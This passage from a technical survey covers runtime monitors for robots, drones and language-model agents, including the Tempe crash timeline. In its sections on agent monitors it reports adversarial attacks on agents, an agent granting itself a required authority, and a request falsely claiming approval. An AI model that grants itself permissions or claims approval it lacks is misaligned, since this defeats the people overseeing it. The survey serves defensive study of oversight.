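| Aircraft | After a command to climb, the altimeter shows a climb within one second | A heavier load |
| Mission | The aircraft reaches each new waypoint within its time limit | A new customer |
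| Operation | The aircraft starts a safe landing within 30 seconds when an emergency helicopter enters the airspace | A new airspace rule |

Revisions are easier when the rule is stored outside the monitor's code. Schirmer shows this with a stricter version of the climbing rule, which requires three rising altimeter readings within a second of the command. This version takes three lines in RTLola, a specification language, but about 40 lines of handwritten code with a timer and shared variables. When the three lines change, a tool can regenerate the monitor. However, a new rule can depend on history that nobody recorded. If the user starts requiring every purchase to have been approved within the past hour, a monitor that never logged approvals can't apply the rule correctly at first.

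Separate rules also help when the agent changes. Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures and measured how often it correctly blocked forbidden requests. When they replaced the agent's language model with a weaker one, the rate fell from 94% to 45% for an agent that only had the procedures in its prompt. The rate stayed at 98% for an agent with the same contracts enforced from outside.

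Often only a value changes, and then the rule can stay as it is. In another of Schirmer's examples, the monitor receives each new waypoint with a time limit, starts a timer and removes it when the aircraft arrives. The rule doesn't refer to any particular waypoint. Each open waypoint takes up memory, so Schirmer recommends restricting how many can be active at once. For the shopping agent, "the price must not exceed the current limit" would still apply after the noon message lowers the limit to $80.

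### One calibrated monitor for a family of formulas

Changing a formula is harder when the monitor has to estimate distances from images. Engineers can train a neural network to estimate the robustness of one formula and then measure the network's errors, but they have to repeat both steps for each new formula. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) presents monitors that need data collection and training only once and can then check any formula in a chosen family.

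The family starts from seven quantities, such as clearance and speed margin. Each can appear in an "always" or "at some time" rule over one of five windows, which reach back 1 to 16 steps. That makes 70 building blocks, which formulas can join with "and" and "or". One of the two designs, the semantic-basis monitor, estimates the robustness of all 70 blocks directly. The other, the rolling monitor, estimates only the seven current values, stores the recent ones and calculates the rest.

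Calibration uses recorded episodes in which the true values are known. The researchers measure how far the network overestimates robustness and choose a margin large enough to cover the error in at least 90% of cases. During operation, the monitor subtracts this margin from its estimate and certifies the situation as safe only if the result is zero or more. One calibration can serve the whole family of formulas because they combine blocks only by taking minimums and maximums, so if the lower bound for every block is below its true value, the lower bound for any combination is too.

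Hoxha and colleagues tested the monitors on a simulated robot crossing the paths of three pedestrians, with 1,000 episodes for calibration and 500 for testing. They also used driving data from Waymo, with 1,066 scenarios for calibration and 567 for testing. The network received small overhead images in both cases. For Waymo, the researchers drew these images from the recorded positions.

For a rule about front clearance over 16 steps, the semantic-basis monitor needed a margin of 0.56 at the crossroad and certified 87% of moments, while the rolling monitor needed 2.25 and certified 60%. Over a single step, the rolling monitor had the smaller margin, 0.21 against 0.33. On the Waymo data, the semantic-basis monitor had the smaller margin at every length tested.

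The 90% guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to a randomly chosen moment and most moments are safe. One safety-critical rule held 96% of the time in the Waymo data. Of the moments when it was violated, the semantic-basis monitor certified 32% as safe, and the rolling monitor certified 10%. A stricter calibration, which covers every moment of an episode together, produced no false certificates in the tests, but it reduced the share of moments that the semantic-basis monitor certified for this rule from 85% to 52%. These results use a margin recalculated for each formula from the stored errors. Recalculating needs no new data, but a single margin for the whole family would be at least as large.

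The method handles new formulas much better than new surroundings. Its guarantee holds only if the episodes in operation are statistically interchangeable with the calibration episodes, and the Waymo test scenarios came from the same pool as the calibration scenarios. Some new thresholds are easy to add. For example, the robustness of "always at least 1.3 m away" is exactly 0.3 less than that of "always at least 1 m away", so the monitor only has to subtract 0.3. A rule about something outside the seven quantities, such as the distance to a forklift, would need new training.

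### Three rule systems for language-model agents

Rules for software agents mostly concern tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks each call before it runs. One of its rules requires the agent to look up a customer before reading an order, and that customer must own the order. Agent-C gives the rules and the trace to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. If no continuation could satisfy the rules, Agent-C rejects the call and has the model generate another.

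VIGIL, a system by Li and colleagues, also uses a solver and can track a particular value through a run. In one recorded run, an agent estimated how a car's camera had moved and used the estimate to pick out moving objects without validating it first. Every call looked harmless on its own, and the final file passed its format check. VIGIL caught the problem with a rule requiring an earlier step to validate any value that a later step uses.

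Kekatos and colleagues divide each policy into spatial, temporal and text-related rules. The spatial rules refer to a graph of physical places and computer systems, whose connections can change during a run. For example, a casualty record must not be able to reach an unauthorised partner's system. If the agent opens a data channel to that partner, it breaks the rule even before any record moves, because the record now has a path. The monitor applies each proposed call to a copy of the current graph, searches that copy for forbidden paths, and allows the real call only if it finds none. A formula that listed the possible paths at the start would be out of date as soon as the channel opened.

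| System | What its rules can refer to | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Calls, earlier outputs, current tool records | 165 ordinary and 34 adversarial customer-service tasks | 100% conformance; 35–80% of ordinary tasks completed, depending on model and domain |
| VIGIL | Recorded calls, their values and outputs | 152 labelled runs, 72 with violations | 69 violations caught; 8 false alarms |
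| Multi-aspect framework | Current connections, past events, text | 18 attacks and 18 harmless runs in two military domains | All attacks blocked and no harmless run refused, under the stricter setting |

These results can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests differed. VIGIL had to match labels people had given to recorded runs, while the other two had to prevent violations of rules their developers had encoded. On the same 152 runs, a language model acting as judge caught 48 violations with five false alarms, and AgentSpec, which checks each action as the agent proposes it, caught 34 with twelve false alarms. In the military tests, 78% of attacks succeeded when only one kind of rule was active, and a third still succeeded with the best pair of rule types.

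### What a perfect conformance score establishes

Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C releases complies with the encoded rules, so a correct implementation should score 100%. The score shows that the implementation worked in these tests. It is also an improvement, since without enforcement Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks but only 24% of adversarial ones.

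Conformance is a poor measure of usefulness, since an agent that refused every request could also score 100%. With the open model Qwen3-32B, Agent-C's retail agent conformed to the policy every time and completed 53% of its tasks, while the unrestricted agent completed only 26% without breaking the policy.

A perfect score also doesn't show that the formulas match the policy. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's account. The encoded condition accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". This condition alone doesn't check that the card exists or belongs to the customer, so the refund tool or another rule would have to do that. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' records, which is a strong assumption for a shop where prices and orders change while the agent works.

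Kekatos and colleagues looked for such gaps in their own framework. It had blocked all nine attacks, but that result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 30%. They therefore generated 400 scenarios in each military domain, which lowered the upper limit to 1.8%, but only for variations on the same seven families of attack. They then found that three tools could put a record in a forbidden place without triggering the spatial check, and that the agent could grant itself the authority a rule required. They fixed both problems, neither of which was visible in the rules.

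Another experiment used 400 simulated missions with a planner that did not know the data-release rules. Without enforcement, the planner broke the rules in 77% of missions and delivered the record in all of them. With enforcement, it never broke the rules but delivered the record in 85% of missions. No permitted facility was reachable in the missions it abandoned.

### When a language model writes the formula

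Few operators can write temporal logic, so all three groups working on customer-service or skill policies have used language models to translate written rules into formulas. Li and colleagues use a language model only to draft the formulas, and use a solver to reach the verdicts. One policy restricted *bulk* calendar changes, but the model's translation left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

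A translation that is too strict is fairly easy to notice, because the monitor stops legitimate work and somebody complains. One that is too permissive is harder to notice because it causes no alarms. For example, if "confirm before deleting or overwriting a file" becomes a rule about deleting only, the monitor won't flag an agent that overwrites files without confirmation.

An ordinary benchmark may not reveal differences between two sets of rules written from the same policy. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into rules and compared them with their handwritten ones. The generated rules included extra checks, yet both sets gave 100% conformance and 42% task completion with a small model. The translation was therefore usable on those tasks, but the two sets could still give different results in cases the tasks never reached.

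Xiao and colleagues add safeguards. Their language model produces a formula with placeholders, and an ordinary program fills these from a fixed list of checkable conditions. The system then translates the formula back into English so a person can compare it with the original. It also tests whether all the contracts can hold at the same time and reports the smallest sets that conflict. This test finds contradictions, but it does not detect a wrong rule that is consistent with all the others.

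Test cases that should pass can expose mistakes in a monitor's rules. In Kekatos and colleagues' framework, one rule looked up an authorisation under the partner's name, while another looked it up under the partner's data domain. The handwritten attack included no authorisation, so both lookups failed, the monitor blocked the attack and the mistake stayed hidden. The researchers then generated harmless cases that differed from attacks only in the fact the rule depended on. When these cases included a valid authorisation, the monitor refused all 33. A similar pair for the calendar policy would be a run that moves one appointment and a run that moves fifty. The first would have exposed the missing word before anyone used the monitor.

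## Getting observations that are complete and recent enough

A monitor cannot apply even a correctly translated rule if the trace lacks the facts the rule refers to. The monitor's designer has to choose which events to record, where and how often to record them, and how to timestamp them. Poor choices can leave the monitor unable to distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one.

### What to record, and where

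AgenticRV, Ferrando's framework for language-model agents, separates recording events from judging them. Pieces of code called adapters sit wherever something observable happens: inside the program that runs the agent, and at the agent's connections to outside tools and other agents. Each adapter turns what it observes into an event with an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and some data. Each monitor receives its own view of these events. *Projection* picks out the fields that the monitor may read, and *abstraction* converts them into the form it needs, such as a few true-or-false values. Either step can discard an event.

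Such filtering protects private data and saves work, but it can also remove something the rule depends on. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when a view is sufficient. Let *b*(*h*) be the right answer after a history *h*, and let obs(*h*) be what the monitor receives of that history. The view is sufficient if, for any two histories *h* and *h*′ that can occur,

obs(*h*) = obs(*h*′) implies *b*(*h*) = *b*(*h*′).

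A monitor can always give the right answer from this view if and only if the condition holds. A monitor must give the same answer whenever it receives the same view, so if two histories produce the same view but need different answers, it will be wrong about at least one of them. If the condition holds, all histories that produce a given view need the same answer, so the monitor can give that answer. This doesn't show that such a monitor is easy to write or fast enough to use.

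The condition fails for the shopping agent if the trace omits the delivery charge. A $98 order with free delivery then looks identical to one that totals $104 with delivery, and no improvement to the monitor's code can distinguish them. The monitor could stay within the budget by refusing both, but it would then refuse a legitimate purchase.

Discarding events can also make a monitor misjudge how long ago something happened. Ferrando's example is an agent that responds to computer incidents and may carry out a repair only if it received approval at most six steps earlier. The monitor measures the approval's age by counting the events it receives. Suppose approval arrives, six diagnostic events follow, and the agent then requests the repair. The approval is seven steps old, so the monitor should refuse. If someone filters out the diagnostic events as irrelevant, the approval appears to be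 one step old and the monitor allows the repair. The filtered history is identical to one in which the repair request came straight after the approval, so the monitor no longer has enough information to apply the rule. Keeping each event's original step number would fix this. If the rule sets its limit in minutes, the monitor needs timestamps instead.

A small experiment by Ferrando shows that a monitor's accuracy can depend on where events are recorded. An agent had to obtain approval for an incident before sending a report about it. The approval happened inside the agent's own program, and the report went out through a connection to an outside tool. The test used seven scripted sequences with eight report requests, six of them unsafe. A monitor that received events from both places made no mistakes. When it received events only from the tool connection, it had no record of any approval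 and blocked both legitimate reports. When Ferrando removed the label linking each event to its incident, the monitor let through a report about one incident based on approval for another.

One request in the same experiment included a claim that approval existed. The monitor ignored the claim because it accepted only the completed approval step as evidence. A language model's statement that it has permission is evidence only of what the model wrote, so a monitor should not record it as a permission.

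### How often to sample

For physical quantities, the designer also has to choose how often to take readings. Suppose the distance between the warehouse robot and the nearest person can change by at most two metres per second, and the sensor takes five readings a second. If two successive readings are both 1.1 m, the person could have approached for 0.1 seconds and retreated for 0.1 seconds between them, so the distance could have dipped by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m, to 0.9 m. Both readings satisfy the rule "stay at least 1 m away", but the robot may have broken it. To exclude this, the monitor has to require readings of at least 1.2 m.

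The possible dip below the lower of two readings is largest when the readings are equal. If they differ, some of the possible movement is used up in getting from one to the other, which leaves less for a dip. *Qualitative and Quantitative Monitoring of Spatio-Temporal Properties with SSTL* (2017) applies the same reasoning to any quantity with a limited rate of change, since every moment between two readings is within half an interval of one of them. For whole formulas, it gives a looser limit on the total error, equal to the maximum rate of change times the sampling interval for each temporal operator. A rule such as "stop within two seconds and then stay still for five" therefore needs more allowance than a simple "always". In *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, Furia and Rossi (2009) studied how far sampled sequences preserve the truth of requirements about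 continuous time, but their main results cover only formulas without nested temporal operators.

The 0.2 m margin applies once the monitor has readings from both ends of the interval. A monitor judging the current distance has only the latest reading, and the person may have been approaching ever since. Just before the next reading arrives, the person could be 0.4 m closer than the latest reading shows.

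| Fastest change in distance | Readings per second | Largest dip between equal readings | Largest drop since the latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 5 | 0.2 m | 0.4 m |
| 2 m/s | 10 | 0.1 m | 0.2 m |
| 2 m/s | 20 | 0.05 m | 0.1 m |
| 6 m/s | 5 | 0.6 m | 1.2 m |
| 6 m/s | 20 | 0.15 m | 0.3 m |

The lower rows show that a margin calculated for walking pace is three times too small if someone sprints. One lost reading doubles the interval and therefore both distances. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.1 m, the required reading rises by another 0.1 m. But with a larger margin, such as 2 m of measured clearance, a robot may be unable to use a narrow aisle.

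The timestamp should record when the sensor took the measurement. Suppose a camera system needs 0.3 seconds to calculate the distance to a person from an image. If the monitor timestamps the result on arrival, the reading looks current even though the person may already be 0.6 m closer. If the reading carries its original measurement time, the monitor can allow for the delay or reject the reading as too old.

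### Reaching a verdict from an incomplete trace

Some events go missing whatever the designer does. Taleb and colleagues describe three broad options for a monitor that can detect the gap: consider every event that could fill it, return "inconclusive", or estimate a probability.

The storeroom rule is "do not enter until the room is cleared". Suppose the monitor receives "robot stops at the door", then a marker for one lost event, then "robot enters". The robot complied if the lost event was the clearance and broke the rule otherwise. A monitor that works through the possibilities can report both verdicts or merge them into "inconclusive". If the trace had contained a clearance before the gap, the robot would have complied whatever the lost event was, and the monitor could report compliance.

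Taleb and colleagues' own method returns the set of possible verdicts and can also report what fraction of the completions leads to each. This fraction can be a misleading estimate of how likely each verdict is. If four kinds of event could fill the gap and only one is a clearance, a quarter of the completions are compliant, but a robot that nearly always waits for clearance probably did so this time too. Estimating the probability requires a model of how the system usually behaves. Some of the surveyed methods learn one from complete traces, often a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved states from observed events. Their estimates depend on the model's accuracy, and a model learned before the night shift started cutting through the aisles may fill a gap with the wrong events.

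Considering every completion also takes time. In Taleb and colleagues' tests, it made monitoring two to eight times slower and increased memory use by less than half. It can take much longer when the order of events is unknown. The survey describes a recording device that stores all the updates from a short period together and loses their order. There are three possible orders if one variable changed once and another changed twice, and 184,756 if each changed ten times. The monitor built for this device spent 97.7% of its running time on the possible sequences. Only about 16% of its traces ended without a definite verdict, partly because most of the rules did not depend on the order within one period.

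Rules differ in how long a gap in the observations leaves their verdict uncertain. One surveyed method handles logging failures, and its example rule is that a web server must not serve a request that a firewall denied within a recent period. A gap in the firewall's log makes the verdict uncertain only while the gap lies inside that period. Another method looks for events that put the monitor in a known state regardless of what came before, so that it can resume after a loss. Both ideas favour rules that depend only on recent events where connections often drop. The verdict on a rule about the whole history, such as "the robot has never entered an occupied room", may stay uncertain for ever after one lost event.

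### When an event is missing and when it is false

Ordinary temporal-logic monitors treat a fact that is absent from the trace as false. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, use a simulated rover that inspects barrels at a nuclear site to show the harm this can do. The rover's monitor sometimes can't tell a cut in a barrel from a rust stain, or one kind of radiation from another.

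In their example, the first barrel has a cut and gamma radiation is present, but neither fact reaches the monitor. As a result, the ordinary monitor gives wrong final verdicts on two rules. One rule describes a rover that finds no cut in a barrel and moves on to the next. The monitor returns "satisfied" because it has no record of a cut. The other rule says that the rover must not abandon its mission unless there is gamma radiation. The rover correctly turns back, but the monitor reports a violation because it has no record of the radiation.

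Ferrando and Malvone's solution is to split every fact into two, one meaning "known to be true" and the other "known to be false". If the monitor can't distinguish a cut from rust, it treats them as a group. It records the group as true only when both are true and as false only when both are false, and otherwise records nothing. The monitor then runs three automata, which track whether the trace could still go on to satisfy the rule, violate it, or leave it undefined. Their combinations give six verdicts:

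- satisfied
- violated
- undefined, when the monitor will never be able to tell
- unknown, but the monitor will never see a violation
- unknown, but the monitor will never see the rule satisfied
- unknown, with every outcome still possible

For the two rules above, the new monitor gives the fourth and fifth verdicts on this list instead of the wrong ones. The rover's software could respond by taking another picture.

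A monitor can often get the missing information by using more resources, such as the battery power needed to run another sensor. Ferrando and Malvone assign each group of confusable facts a resource requirement and an estimated value for the rule, and the monitor chooses the best combination within a budget. In the rover example, separating cuts from rust takes 2 units, separating the kinds of radiation takes 3, and the budget is 3. The monitor detects a violation of a combined rule, which requires both distinctions, by separating the kinds of radiation in one time window and cuts from rust in the next.

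With the opposite order, however, the monitor would have missed the violation, because the relevant radiation reading came early. The two options had equal estimated value, and a tie-breaking rule happened to pick the right one. In a test on 10,000 random formulas and 100 random traces, a better way of estimating value reduced "undefined" verdicts from 3.0% to 1.7%, while nearly half of all verdicts remained completely unknown. Results on random formulas are weak evidence about real missions, but the radiation example shows that a monitor that switches sensors on and off in a rapidly changing environment may miss an event because the relevant sensor is off when it happens.

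### Putting events from several machines in order

When events come from several machines, their timestamps come from several clocks. For large, geographically spread systems, *Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) assumes *partial synchrony* rather than a shared global clock, meaning that a synchronisation algorithm keeps the difference between any two clocks below a fixed limit, ε. If two timestamps from different machines are more than ε apart, the order of the events is certain, but if they are closer, either event could have come first. The order of the storeroom clearance and the robot's entry, logged 0.1 seconds apart, is therefore ambiguous when ε is 0.2 seconds but certain when ε is 0.01 seconds.

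The number of ambiguous pairs grows as events become more frequent. If two machines each record ten events a second and ε is 0.2 seconds, each event on one machine has an uncertain order relative to about four on the other. At a hundred events a second, that rises to about forty. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) avoids listing all the orders by using a simpler description that covers every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. If the rule holds for everything in the description, it holds for the real run. However, an impossible behaviour can break the rule and leave the monitor without a definite answer.

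Clock differences also affect freshness checks. If a reading must be no more than 0.5 seconds old and the sensor's clock may differ from the monitor's by up to 0.2 seconds, the monitor can safely accept only readings that appear to be at most 0.3 seconds old.

Messages can carry imprecise times, and they can also arrive late. One method in Taleb and colleagues' survey starts with the timeline as a single unknown interval and splits it whenever a message arrives. The monitor can settle an interval once it can rule out further events there. If every message arrives within two seconds, waiting two seconds is enough. But *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) uses a model in which delays can be unlimited, so no waiting time is long enough. Numbering the messages helps because an unbroken sequence shows that no message sent before the latest one is still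 on its way.

AgenticRV uses a simpler method and orders events by when they are delivered. This is usually safe for permissions, since a late approval only delays the agent, but a late cancellation is more dangerous. If a supervisor withdraws approval at noon and the message takes three seconds to arrive, the monitor will allow a payment requested one second after noon. Permissions that expire unless someone renews them limit this risk.

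The order of some events can be determined without clocks. If the robot received the clearance message before it entered, the clearance came first, even if the timestamps show the reverse. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (2026) applies this kind of reasoning, about which events could have influenced which, to groups of language-model agents.

### Agents that join or leave

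A change in the group of robots can change whether a rule is satisfied, even when every message arrives. Suppose a majority of the robots must confirm that an aisle is clear before a forklift enters. Three confirmations are enough for five robots, but the contractor's two additional robots raise the requirement to four. A monitor using the old list would let the forklift in after three.

*Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) analyses what happens when the list of members reaches the monitor separately from the events. If a robot stops reporting, it may have left, or something may have suppressed its reports. A monitor with an out-of-date list cannot tell which, so Ferrando's condition fails. The paper proposes sending "joined" and "left" records through the same durable, numbered channel as all other events. A "left" record then explains why a robot stopped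 reporting, and the lack of one points to a fault. The record must not be lost in transit, or the monitor will again be unable to tell the two cases apart.

Leaving doesn't cancel a robot's unfinished duties. If a robot was supposed to inspect aisle 4 and left without doing so, the aisle is still uninspected. The departure record lets the monitor report that failure instead of giving no verdict. A crashed robot can't report its own departure, so another component has to detect the loss and record it.

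### One central monitor or many local ones

A central monitor receives every event and can check rules that involve several agents. AgenticRV uses this simpler design, but Ferrando leaves clock synchronisation and the reconstruction of distributed traces out of the model. Every event has to cross the network before it can affect a verdict, and a broken connection or a failed computer can stop all checking.

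The alternative is to give each component its own monitor. The robot's monitor can then check its distance from people without waiting for the network, and only rules that involve other machines need messages. *Distributed Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2024) presents an algorithm for such a system, in which monitors exchange information without waiting for one another and may have only partial or imprecise information about the other components' behaviour. The algorithm is sound and complete for rules written as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. That guarantee covers only what the monitors can infer from the information they have, so a robot could still hit a forklift that its monitor has no information about.

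Distributing the monitor doesn't remove the overhead of ordering events either. The 2017 work on partially synchronous systems shows that any monitor involves a tradeoff among accuracy, concurrency and efficiency. A mixed design makes sense for the warehouse. Each robot would run its own collision checks, where delay is most dangerous, and a central monitor would check rules such as the forklift majority, where waiting a second does little harm.

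### Detectors that make mistakes

Many events are the output of a fallible detector, such as a classifier that estimates whether a file contains personal data. A simple monitor turns each estimate into yes or no, which loses information. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two messages that might refer to a confidential project, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor treats both as harmless and lets an agent send material based on them to an outside service. But the probability that at least one refers to the project is 0.59 if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

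The independence assumption is often wrong, because detectors tend to repeat their mistakes. If a redaction tool misses a name on its first pass through a file, it will probably miss the name on the second. A monitor that treats the two passes as independent would square a 10% failure rate and report a 1% risk, although the true risk may still be 10%.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore calculate the highest risk that the individual error rates allow, however the errors are correlated. In their main example, an agent redacts file A, combines it with file B and sends the result to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. A leak occurs if A is sensitive and redaction fails, or if B is sensitive.

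| Step | If errors are independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A is sensitive and redaction fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 = 0.10 |
| This happens, or B is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.20 − 0.018 = 0.272 | 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30 |

The worst case occurs when redaction fails only on sensitive versions of A, and never when B is sensitive. If company policy blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more, the worst-case monitor blocks this transfer and the other monitor allows it.

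An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and 20 facts give more than a million combinations. The researchers use an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. They prove that its result is never below the exact worst case, so it may block too much but never too little if the error rates are right.

The researchers tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 runs of tool-using agents, with randomly generated error rates, and left out cases too large for the exact calculation. At a risk limit of 20%, the method blocked the same shell sequences as the exact calculation. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% of them when it drew each error rate from within its possible range, but 96% when it used the top of the range. Most of the shortfall at this limit therefore seems to have come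 from optimistic error rates rather than from assuming independence. When the inputs were known to be strongly correlated, assuming independence led to too much blocking, and only 61% of the blocked actions needed to be blocked, compared with 98% for the new method. All these scores measure agreement with a calculated risk, not how many real leaks the monitor would stop.

The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for the agent tasks and about 1.9 seconds for a set of larger security problems. Those delays may be acceptable before sending a file, but they are slow for a moving robot. The worst-case risk also grows over long runs. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that at least one is sensitive is 100%, compared with 64% if the files were independent. The monitor would then block almost everything unless someone supplied information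 about the correlations between files.

The monitor's risk estimate depends on the individual error rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose measuring these on representative examples and using the upper end of a confidence interval. For example, a tool with no failures in 100 trials gets a failure rate of about 3% at 95% confidence. They also assume that attackers can't make the tool fail more often. The worst-case estimate allows for any correlation between failures, but not for error rates that have changed since they were measured. If a new document format raises the redaction tool's failure rate from 10% to 30%, the worst-case risk in the example rises to 50%, but the monitor still reports 30%.

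## Reaching a verdict before the action takes effect

A risk estimate that takes 0.3 seconds is usually fast enough for an agent about to send a file, because the system can delay the transfer. A moving robot gets closer to whatever is in front of it while its monitor calculates, so the monitor has to reach a verdict while braking can still prevent a collision.

### How much time there is

Suppose a robot is travelling at 3 m/s towards a person standing 4 m ahead, and its brakes can slow it at 3 m/s². Its braking distance is

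*v*²/2*a* = 3²/(2 × 3) = 1.5 m

That leaves 2.5 m, which the robot covers in about 0.83 seconds. For any distance *d*, speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the time left before braking must begin is

*t* = *d*/*v* − *v*/2*a*

Sensing, computation, communication and the response of the brakes all have to fit into this time. Here is one way to divide it, with illustrative figures:

| Step | Longest time |
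|---|---|
| Wait for the next camera image | 0.10 s |
| Locate the person in the image | 0.15 s |
| Reach a verdict | 0.20 s |
| Send the stop command | 0.05 s |
| Brakes begin to act | 0.15 s |
| Total | 0.65 s |

The robot has 0.18 seconds to spare. This calculation has to use the longest times, not the averages, because if the monitor usually takes 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes 0.5, the total sometimes reaches 0.95 seconds and the robot doesn't stop in time.

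A change in the surroundings can use up the spare time too:

| Situation | Time before braking must begin |
|---|---|
| Original case | 0.83 s |
| Robot slows to 2 m/s | 1.67 s |
| Slippery floor reduces braking to 2 m/s² | 0.58 s |
| Person is 3 m ahead | 0.50 s |
| Person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s | 0.38 s |
| Person walks towards the robot at 2 m/s | 0.10 s |

A delay of 0.65 seconds is too long in the last four rows. The last figure is so small because someone walking towards the robot shortens the distance both before braking begins and during the second that braking takes.

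A slow monitor can be safe if the robot moves slowly enough, so a designer can also start from the delay and work out a safe speed. If the whole process takes *T* seconds, the robot brakes at *a* m/s², and a stationary person is *d* metres away, the highest speed at which the robot can still stop in time is √(*a*²*T*² + 2*ad*) − *aT*. With the same brakes and 4 m of clear space, a two-second delay allows 1.7 m/s and a ten-second delay allows 0.4 m/s.

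### Late recognition in the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct what its driving software did in the seconds before the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
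|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the last two predictions |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
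| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; software recognises an emergency but holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Human operator takes the wheel |

The software could brake at no more than 7 m/s². Its designers had also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. These figures imply that stopping from 44.6 mph would have taken about 42 m, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the impact. The software therefore had about 3.5 seconds after the first radar detection to reach a verdict, but it took 4.4 seconds to recognise the emergency.

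The software spent most of that time on interpretation rather than sensing. It never classified the woman as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions, which showed that she was crossing. It then treated an "other" object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane.

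When the software did recognise the emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. The car travelled about 19 m in that second. Afterwards, the software still did not brake hard, because its design allowed hard braking only if that could prevent the collision, not to make it less severe.

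The operator was the final safeguard, but the software gave no signal when the pause began. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact, which could hardly have helped, since the operator had taken three seconds to take control after an alert earlier in the same trip. The operator had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

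Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system braked 1.4 seconds before the impact and avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph. The car could avoid her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to move out of its path. The simulations assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

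After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and let the software brake even when it could only reduce the impact. The software also now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could increase braking faster, by up to 20 m/s² per second, which cut the time to reach 7 m/s² from 1.4 to 0.35 seconds. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the new software on sensor data from the crash, which it had already studied, and said that the software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but this was based only on driving at up to 25 mph.

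### A fast alarm and a slower judgement

Distance measurements can miss some dangers. A drone's sensors may confirm that a rooftop landing pad is flat and unobstructed even though the building is on fire. A large language model can often recognise this kind of hazard from a description, but may take several seconds to answer. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) combines a fast detector with a slow language model, and adds a planner that keeps the drone able to continue or switch to a fallback plan until the language model answers.

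The fast detector only has to decide whether a scene is unusual. A program that recognises objects turns the camera image into a short description, and a small language model converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions. The detector then compares this vector, *e*, with stored vectors *eᵢ* from earlier normal operation. In its simplest form, the score is

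*s* = −maxᵢ cos(*e*, *eᵢ*)

The score is high when nothing in the records resembles the current scene. In their accuracy tests, the researchers set the threshold so that 95% of normal observations scored below it. About one normal observation in twenty would raise a false alarm, so the drone can't abandon its mission at every alarm.

After an alarm, the larger language model receives the description of the scene and a list of fallbacks, each ending in a region where the drone can stay safely, such as an open field. It then outputs whether the drone may continue or should take a particular fallback. The designers choose a number of time steps, *K*, within which they expect the answer.

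At every step, the planner calculates the normal route and a route to each available fallback region. All the fallback routes must share their first *K* steps. After an alarm, the drone moves only in ways that keep these routes possible, which usually means slowing down. Without this restriction, a drone flying at 2.5 m/s would cover almost 4 m during a 1.5-second wait and might no longer be able to reach the field.

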